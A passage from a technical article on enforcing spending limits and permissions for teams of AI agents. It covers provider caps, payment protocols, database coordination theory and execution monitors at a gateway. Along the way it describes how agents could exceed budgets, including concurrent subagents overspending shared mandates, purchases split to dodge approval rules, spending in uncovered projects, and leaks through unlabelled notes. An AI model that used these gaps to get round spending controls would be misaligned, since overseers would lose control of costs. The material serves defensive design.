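| OpenAI API alert | A notification goes out | Stops nothing | Continue, as do new ones |
| OpenAI API hard limit | Requests fail | "Not instantaneous" | A small amount of extra usage may go through |
| Anthropic API limit | Requests fail | No published delay | No published rule |
| Anthropic Team and seat-based Enterprise limit | The next request fails | After Anthropic has calculated the last request's cost | Can finish over the limit |
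| Google Cloud spend cap | New usage of one service pauses | After a delay, about 10 minutes for Gemini API caps in AI Studio | Finish, and Google charges for them |
| AWS Budgets | A notification goes out, and AWS can also apply a policy that blocks new resources | Data updates typically come 8–12 hours apart | An alert doesn't stop them |

Anthropic's support page *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* explains that a user can exceed the limit because Anthropic checks it before a request and calculates the cost afterwards. Khan measured the same late counting in other software. OpenAI similarly says that a task in ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu may finish slightly over a user's limit.

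Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* states that Google finishes and bills for requests already in progress when spending reaches the cap, and it advises customers to set the cap slightly below what they can afford. Google enforces the cap using estimated costs at list prices because actual costs can take more than a day to appear. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about 10 minutes and makes users responsible for any overrun during that time.

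A rough formula shows how much margin to leave. If agents spend v dollars a minute, the cap takes D minutes to act, and n requests costing up to c dollars each are still running when it does, the overrun is at most about

vD + nc.

The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour spent more than $830 a minute. With a 10-minute delay, it could have exceeded its cap by over $8,300. AWS Budgets typically updates every eight hours, and at that rate the agent could have spent $400,000 between updates. AWS warns that costs can pass the threshold before a notification arrives.

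A rate limit keeps v small. At $50 per million output tokens, a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute would hold spending on output to $5 a minute, or $50 over a 10-minute delay. Input tokens and any other models the agents can use would need limits too. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits for most of its models.

### Spending that a provider's cap leaves out

Provider caps can also fail complete mediation within a single company. Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces, each with its own limit. But a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some usage there, including Claude Managed Agents sessions and some uses of Claude Code. The organization-wide limit covers that usage, so it is the safer place for a hard cap.

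Google's cap applies to one service in one project. An agent with permission to use a second project could keep spending there. Storage and rented computers also keep running and adding charges after the cap takes effect. If an administrator then lifts the cap, it won't trigger again that month unless somebody raises the amount.

A team of agents can spend more in total than its group limit. In Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, a group limit applies to each member separately, so ten members under a $500 limit can spend $5,000 between them. The API also reports each member's spending so far, but Anthropic calls this figure "informational, not transactional" and warns that it may read zero when the real figure is unavailable. A budget check that relied on it would then approve requests from members who had already reached their limit.

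A provider can also change what a limit does. Willison (2024), in *15th May 2024*, quoted OpenAI's interface as stating that requests would be rejected once a project passed its monthly cap. A user in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* later reported that, according to OpenAI's support staff, project limits now only triggered notifications. OpenAI now offers hard limits again for projects and organizations, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists one for individual API keys. A company should test a cap with a small amount before relying on it, and repeat the test from time to time.

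When a cap stops an agent, the harness should read the error before retrying. Anthropic's monthly cap returns the same type of error as a temporary rate limit, but retries fail until the next month or somebody raises the cap.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Most of these caps cover model calls and cloud services, not ordinary purchases such as fonts and photographs. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for those purchases in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

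AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how a user can approve purchases in advance:

1. The user approves a set of constraints on a trusted screen. This creates an open mandate, which also names the key that the agent must use.
2. The agent finds something to buy and signs a closed mandate for that exact transaction.
3. The party that has to accept the purchase checks the closed mandate against the constraints and rejects any constraint it doesn't recognize.
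4. That party returns a signed receipt.

One sample mandate allows the agent to buy one pair of a particular shoe from one merchant within an hour. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant gets a mandate for the items, and a separate payment mandate goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider (the company that supplies the payment details). An open payment mandate can include a budget. Eco, a payments company, also lists a price range and a maximum number of repeat payments as possible constraints.

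A price range can be checked against a single closed mandate, but a budget for several purchases needs a running total. In AP2's authorization model, the agent narrows the open mandate after each successful receipt. Suppose three subagents share an open mandate with a $30 budget, and each signs a $20 closed mandate with a different seller before any receipt arrives. Each payment is under $30, but the total is $60.

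The credential provider is well placed to prevent this because under AP2 it receives the payment mandates and must be sent the receipts. It would have to reserve the $20 before releasing the payment details, and every payment under the mandate would have to go through it. Unless someone other than the agent keeps a running total, a faulty agent could exceed the budget by failing to narrow its own mandate.

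AP2 handles replays, in which the same signed message is used a second time, better than concurrent use. Each closed payment mandate contains a fingerprint of the checkout it pays for, so nobody can use it for a different order. If the same mandate arrives twice, the merchant can recognize the order. But the three subagents sign three different mandates for three real orders, so all three pass a replay check.

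*Evidence Challenge* (2026), a draft internet standard for requesting proof of authorization, makes the same distinction. Its one-time number covers a single presentation of the evidence and doesn't reserve the action.

### Tokens, signed payments and wallets

A payment token for an agent, such as a Stripe shared payment token, can have a maximum amount and work with only one seller. That limits the damage if the seller or a thief misuses it. It doesn't cap the agents' total spending, because each token has its own limit. With a $20 token for a font company and another for a photo library, the agents can spend $40. The card's issuer can enforce a limit on the total if the company running the agents sets one on the card itself.

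Zhu and Wang describe the same gap in AIP, a protocol that passes an agent's identity and permissions between services. When one agent delegates to another, the dollar ceiling in its token cannot rise. But the ceiling applies to each token separately, so the software running the agents still has to add up what they spend.

The x402 protocol, which appears in one of AP2's samples, lets a web service charge for a single request. The server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached. In the basic version, the signature covers the amount, the recipient and a one-time number. The program that manages the digital currency accepts each number only once, so the same signed payment can't be used twice. Three agents that share a wallet can still sign three different payments, and only the wallet's balance limits the total.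 If the wallet holds $30, one $20 payment succeeds and the next fails.

This moves some of the risk to the seller. A seller that checks the signature and delivers before the money has moved is exposed to the check-then-act race, because another payment may empty the wallet in between.

A smart-contract wallet can enforce a limit lower than its balance. It is an account on a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, whose rules are a program on that ledger:

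```
if spent + amount > limit:
    fail
spent = spent + amount
send(amount, seller)
```

The ledger processes conflicting transactions one after another, and if any step fails, it undoes the whole transaction. The check, the new total and the transfer are therefore atomic. The buyer's own database can't make these steps atomic for a card payment. However, the limit covers only that wallet, and it fails if an agent has an owner's key that can change the rules. If the total resets at midnight, agents with a $100 daily limit can also spend $100 just before the reset and another $100 just after.

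| Method | What the limit covers | Who keeps a total | Same payment sent twice | Different payments at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | One purchase, or a budget for several | The agent, and the credential provider if it also counts | The merchant can recognize the order | Can exceed the budget if only the agents count |
| Token for one seller | That token | The token's issuer, for that token | The issuer can reject a used token | Tokens for different sellers don't share a total |
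| x402, basic version | One payment | The ledger, as the wallet's balance | The ledger rejects it | All succeed if the balance covers them |
| Smart-contract wallet with a limit | All payments from the wallet | The program on the ledger | The ledger rejects it | Those that would exceed the limit fail |

For the website, the company could put the remaining $30 on a separate card with no automatic refill. After A's purchase, the issuer would decline B's $20 order even if B sent it from a shell. However, the issuer receives the price and the seller's name but usually not the list of items, so a rule about which photographs B may buy still needs a check at the gateway. That check works only if B can't get the card number.

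## Which invariants can be enforced atomically

Three agents that can't communicate can each keep to a $50 cap on single purchases, but they can keep to a joint cap of $100 only if somebody has divided the money beforehand. Database researchers have a general test for which rules need communication, and security researchers have worked out which rules one program can enforce on another by watching it. A developer who wants a hard limit needs both results, because software can't enforce some rules no matter how well the agents communicate.

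### When separate decisions can be merged

Coordination is communication that processes must complete before they can act safely. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, asked when a database can do without it. Suppose each agent works on its own copy of the records, and the software merges the copies later. A set of operations is invariant-confluent for a rule if merging valid copies always gives valid records. Write I(D) for "state D obeys the rule" and D₁ ⊔ D₂ for the merged state. Then

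I(D₁ ⊔ D₂)

must hold for any two states D₁ and D₂ that the copies can reach from the same starting point without breaking the rule.

Bailis and colleagues prove that agents can work without coordination exactly when this condition holds. Each copy can then check its own changes and carry on. Otherwise, no design can keep the rule, answer every request without waiting for other copies, and also reconcile the copies. The proof of this impossibility resembles the earlier argument about two offices that lose their connection.

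Take an account that holds $30 and must never fall below $0, and let two copies each perform one operation:

| Operation on each copy | First copy | Second copy | Merged | Needs coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit $20 | $50 | $50 | $70 | No |
| Withdraw $20 | $10 | $10 | −$10 | Yes |
| Claim one particular domain name | A owns it | B owns it | Two owners | Yes |
| Take any unused order number | A-1 | B-1 | A-1 and B-1 | No |

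Spending under a total cap needs coordination, as the withdrawals do, while refunds, like deposits, do not. Order numbers need no coordination if each copy has its own range, and random idempotency keys avoid it in much the same way. Numbers that must run in sequence without gaps need coordination. *IPA* (2018), which classifies application rules, also finds that sequential numbers and numeric limits generally need it.

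Live permissions resemble another case that Bailis and colleagues analyse, in which a database requires every employee to belong to an existing department. Adding employees is safe, but deleting a department isn't, because another copy of the database may be adding somebody to it at the same time. The same conflict arises when an agent uses an approval while a manager is withdrawing it. Deleting the employees' records along with the department resolves the conflict in the database, but a company that withdraws an approval can't delete a payment already made under it.

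*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) brings this result and several related ones into one framework. Its central idea is the commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out something still possible. In an election with three voters, an official can announce the winner after two votes for the same candidate, because the last ballot can't change the result. Closing the polls when two candidates have one vote each is a commitment, because the last ballot could still decide the winner. Similarly, if total spending can only rise, an agent that reads $90 can refuse a $20 purchase immediately, because the total will never fall enough to allow it. Approving the purchase at $70 is a commitment, because another agent could still have spent the same money. An agent can therefore safely refuse a purchase based on an out-of-date total, but can't safely approve one.

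Coordination slows transactions down. Bailis and colleagues calculate that conflicting transactions can run at about 12 a second when they have to coordinate between Virginia and Oregon, and at about 2 a second across all eight of the Amazon locations in their data. That would be too slow for a busy website, but 2 a second still allows 7,200 purchases an hour. For most teams of agents, the more serious drawback is having to stop when the connection fails.

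Often only a small part of the work needs coordination. Ten of the twelve rules in TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, are invariant-confluent. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. Bailis and colleagues prepared each order under a temporary number and assigned the real one in a quick final step on a single server. Their database then handled 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers. Budget reservations also need coordination for only a small part of the work.

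### One shared wallet or several separate ones

In the consensus problem, several processes each propose a value and must agree on one of those values, even if some processes crash. The consensus number of a type of shared object is the largest number of processes that can solve this problem using only objects of that type and ordinary read-write memory. The solution must be wait-free, meaning that every operation finishes whatever the other processes do. Read-write memory alone has consensus number 1, so even two processes can't reach consensus with it. As *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (2026) explains, processes can't build an object with a higher consensus number out of objects with a lower one.

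*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) applied this measure to accounts that hold money. It showed that when each account has one owner, a digital currency can prevent double spending without everybody agreeing on the order of all transfers. Many people had assumed that this agreement was necessary. Such single-owner accounts have consensus number 1. If the owner reads a balance of $30 and then pays $20, other people can only have added money in the meantime, so the balance still covers the payment.

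An account with k owners has consensus number k. The proof uses the account itself to hold an election. With three agents, the account starts at $6, and each agent writes down its proposal and then tries to withdraw a different amount:

| Agent | Tries to withdraw | Balance left if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $1 |
| 2 | $4 | $2 |
| 3 | $3 | $3 |

For example, three agents with competing proposals share an account holding $6, and they try to withdraw $5, $4 and $3 respectively. Any two withdrawals would total at least $7, so only one can succeed. The remaining balance shows which agent succeeded, and all three adopt its proposal. In general, the account starts with $2k, and agent p, numbered from 1 to k, tries to withdraw 2k − p dollars. A shared account therefore lets k agents agree, which ordinary memory can't do. Conversely, if the k owners can agree on the order of their withdrawals,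 they can run the account safely, so the largest number of agents that can use the account to reach agreement is exactly k.

It follows that agents can't run a shared wallet safely just by reading and writing shared notes, unless they accept the risk of getting stuck. They could build a lock from such notes, but if the agent holding it crashed, the others would wait forever. They need something that puts their payments in order, such as a database with conditional updates, a card issuer or a ledger. A company that already has such a database can use it for this.

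With separate wallets, each agent only has to order its own payments, though some money may sit idle, as with any split budget.

The proof's "one owner" condition assumes that an owner never starts a transfer before the previous one has returned. An agent that makes two payments in parallel counts as two owners, and so does a restarted agent whose old process is still running. Even a private wallet therefore needs a queue or a lock in its own software.

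Only an account's owners have to agree with each other. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) points out that two people who share an account could settle a conflict with a phone call, because nobody else has to trust their method. In Guerraoui and colleagues' design, owners can also run the agreement themselves if more than two thirds of them behave correctly, which for three owners means all three. If too many misbehave, their account may freeze, but they still can't spend the same money twice, and other accounts keep working.

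### What a monitor can enforce

A gateway that checks tool calls is an execution monitor, a program that watches another program's steps and stops it before a forbidden one. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Each violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

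| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending never exceeds $100 | Yes | One particular purchase crosses the cap |
| Sellers eventually deliver what the agents pay for | No | However long the agents wait, a seller may still deliver |
| Nobody can infer a secret from the agents' messages | No | It depends on what the agents would have sent if the secret had been different |

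A monitor can enforce only part of an "exactly once" rule for payments. It can refuse a second payment, but it can't ensure that the first reaches the seller.

Adding a deadline does not always make a rule enforceable. "The seller delivers within three days" is a safety property, because there is a definite moment when the seller is late, but a monitor can't prevent time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. In the paper's example, a monitor can block logins for three units of time after a failure, but can't ensure that every request gets a delivery within three units.

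A gateway can prevent an agent from sending an order, but it can only observe time passing, a price rising or, usually, a manager changing their mind. The wording of a rule can therefore decide whether software can enforce it. The rule "No server runs without a live approval" is broken the instant the manager withdraws approval, before any software can react. The rule "Agents never start a server without a live approval" can be broken only by starting a server, which the gateway can refuse to do. Shutting down servers that are already running when approval is withdrawn is still worthwhile, but they will have run briefly without approval.

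Basin and colleagues also require a monitor to be sound, meaning that it stops every run that breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves alone every run that obeys it. Refusing all purchases would be sound but not transparent. Generous reservations are also sound, but they aren't fully transparent because they block some purchases that would have stayed within the limit.

Both theories describe a monitor that receives actions one at a time. A gateway for concurrent agents has to create that sequence itself by deciding on each request and recording the decision in one atomic step.

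### Six kinds of limit

The table applies these results to the kinds of limits people put on agents. Local enforcement means each agent's own software can enforce the limit without contacting any other system. Every row assumes agents can't bypass the check.

| Limit | State the check needs | Is local enforcement enough? | Cheapest sound mechanism | Main assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
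| Cap on one call | The request | Yes | A comparison before sending | The seller charges no more than the order allows | One purchase can exceed its cap |
| Cap on total spending | Settled and reserved amounts | Only within a share set aside in advance | A conditional update that reserves the highest possible cost | No charge exceeds its reservation | The total can exceed the cap |
| Count or rate quota | Recent calls and the clock | Only within a share of the quota | A conditional update at the service that receives the calls | The service counts every call by one clock | Too many calls get through in one period |
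| Exactly once | Whether the service has already executed this key | No | An idempotency key saved before the first attempt, plus retries | The service remembers the key for longer than a request can be delayed | The action can happen twice |
| Act only while permission is live | The approval's current state | No | A check in the same transaction as the action | One database holds both | An action can follow a withdrawal |
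| Hotel only with a matching flight | Bookings at both companies | No | Booking and cancelling in a safe order | The airline doesn't cancel by itself | A hotel booking exists without a flight |

Rate quotas depend on the clock but are still enforceable, because the passing of time only makes room for more calls. However, a quota enforced at a gateway may not hold at the service. If the gateway allows 60 calls in one minute and 60 in the next, and the network delays the first batch, up to 120 could reach the service in the same minute.

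### A flight and a hotel with no common transaction

Because the airline and the hotel commit their bookings separately, no buyer can keep the rule "both or neither at every moment". The rule in the table is weaker and forbids only a hotel without a flight. A single agent can keep it by acting in the right order:

1. Book the flight and wait for confirmation.
2. Book the hotel.
3. To undo the trip, cancel the hotel, wait for confirmation, and only then cancel the flight.

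If the hotel's reply to the cancellation gets lost, the agent has to keep the flight until it knows the outcome. Two agents can still break the rule if one books the hotel while the other cancels the flight. To prevent this, each agent must hold a lock on the trip in the buyer's own database until its step is finished. The airline can still cancel the flight itself, which the buyer can observe but not prevent.

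The traveller may also end up with a flight and nowhere to stay. If that is unacceptable, the agent can ask both companies for a free hold and confirm only once it has both. This makes a half-finished booking much less likely, but one hold could still expire after the agent has confirmed the other. To prevent that, each company would have to keep its hold open until it learned the outcome, and few hotels would take a room off the market indefinitely. Peng and Wu argue that if a provider can't support a guarantee, the developer should either not deploy the system or openly weaken the guarantee. For trips, the developer could promise to refund a half-finished booking instead of promising that one will never happen.

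### An approval in one service and the payment in another

A payment conflicts with the withdrawal of its approval, so one has to wait for the other. If the payment waits, the approval service locks the approval, the payment service commits the payment, and the approval service then releases the lock. This prevents any payment after a withdrawal, but agents can't pay while the approval service is down.

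To make the withdrawal wait instead, the approval service can issue single-use permits that expire, as CommitGate does. When the manager clicks "withdraw", the service stops issuing permits, but reports the withdrawal as complete only once every outstanding permit has been used or has expired. If permits last five seconds, the manager waits at most about five seconds, plus an allowance for clock differences, and no payment can happen after the report. Waiting stops no more payments than reporting success immediately would, but the manager learns when payments have stopped.

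Both methods require the payment service to take part. An ordinary seller won't check the company's permits, so the buyer's gateway is the last place to stop a purchase. Withdrawing a permit can therefore stop only orders that haven't left the gateway.

### A cost known only afterwards

Zhu and Wang state that their protocol doesn't support a hard bound on spending if nobody can enforce a maximum charge for an action. A developer can avoid many such cases by changing the kind of purchase.

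Suppose an agent rents a server at $0.50 an hour until somebody shuts it down. The gateway reserves $12 for one day and plans to send a shutdown request after 24 hours. If that request fails, the cost passes $12 even though no agent has taken any further action. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the violation is caused by the passage of time, which the gateway can't control.

A rental that ends unless the agent renews it doesn't have this problem. Each renewal is a new order, which the gateway can refuse if the budget is too low. This requires the provider to stop both the server and the charges when the paid period ends. Paying from a card with $12 on it is not quite as good, because the company may still owe the rest after the card declines the charge.

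Some sellers won't name a maximum price. The agent can then reserve more than similar purchases have cost, but the cap is only as reliable as that estimate. If the company can't accept the risk, the agent shouldn't make the purchase.

### Rules about meaning and purpose

Suppose a company requires approval for purchases above $500, and two agents each order $300 of equipment from the same seller. The orders don't show whether the agents split one purchase to avoid the rule, because that depends on their purpose. Basin and colleagues' definition of enforceability requires a program that can always decide, from the actions so far, whether the next one is allowed. A rule that requires approval once the day's orders from any one seller exceed $500 meets this definition. It is a cap on a total, so a conditional update can enforce it. The rule catches these two orders, but it also delays some innocent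 ones and misses a purchase split between two sellers.

A language model could judge the purpose instead, but the gateway would then enforce its mistakes as faithfully as its correct decisions.

Rules about secrets also need a substitute. Schneider's example is a monitor that stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". This can fail when there are several agents and each has its own monitor. Suppose agent A reads a customer file and writes a note about it, and agent B reads the note and sends an email. B's monitor allows the email because B never opened the file.

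One fix is a single flag for the whole team, which the gateway checks atomically with every message. Another is to attach a label to A's note that switches B's monitor to "file read" when B opens it. The label needs no coordination, because it arrives with the information. This approach fails if the agents have any channel that drops labels, such as a shared folder the monitors don't cover. With either fix, once B has read the note, B can't even send an email announcing that the website is finished unless a person releases it.
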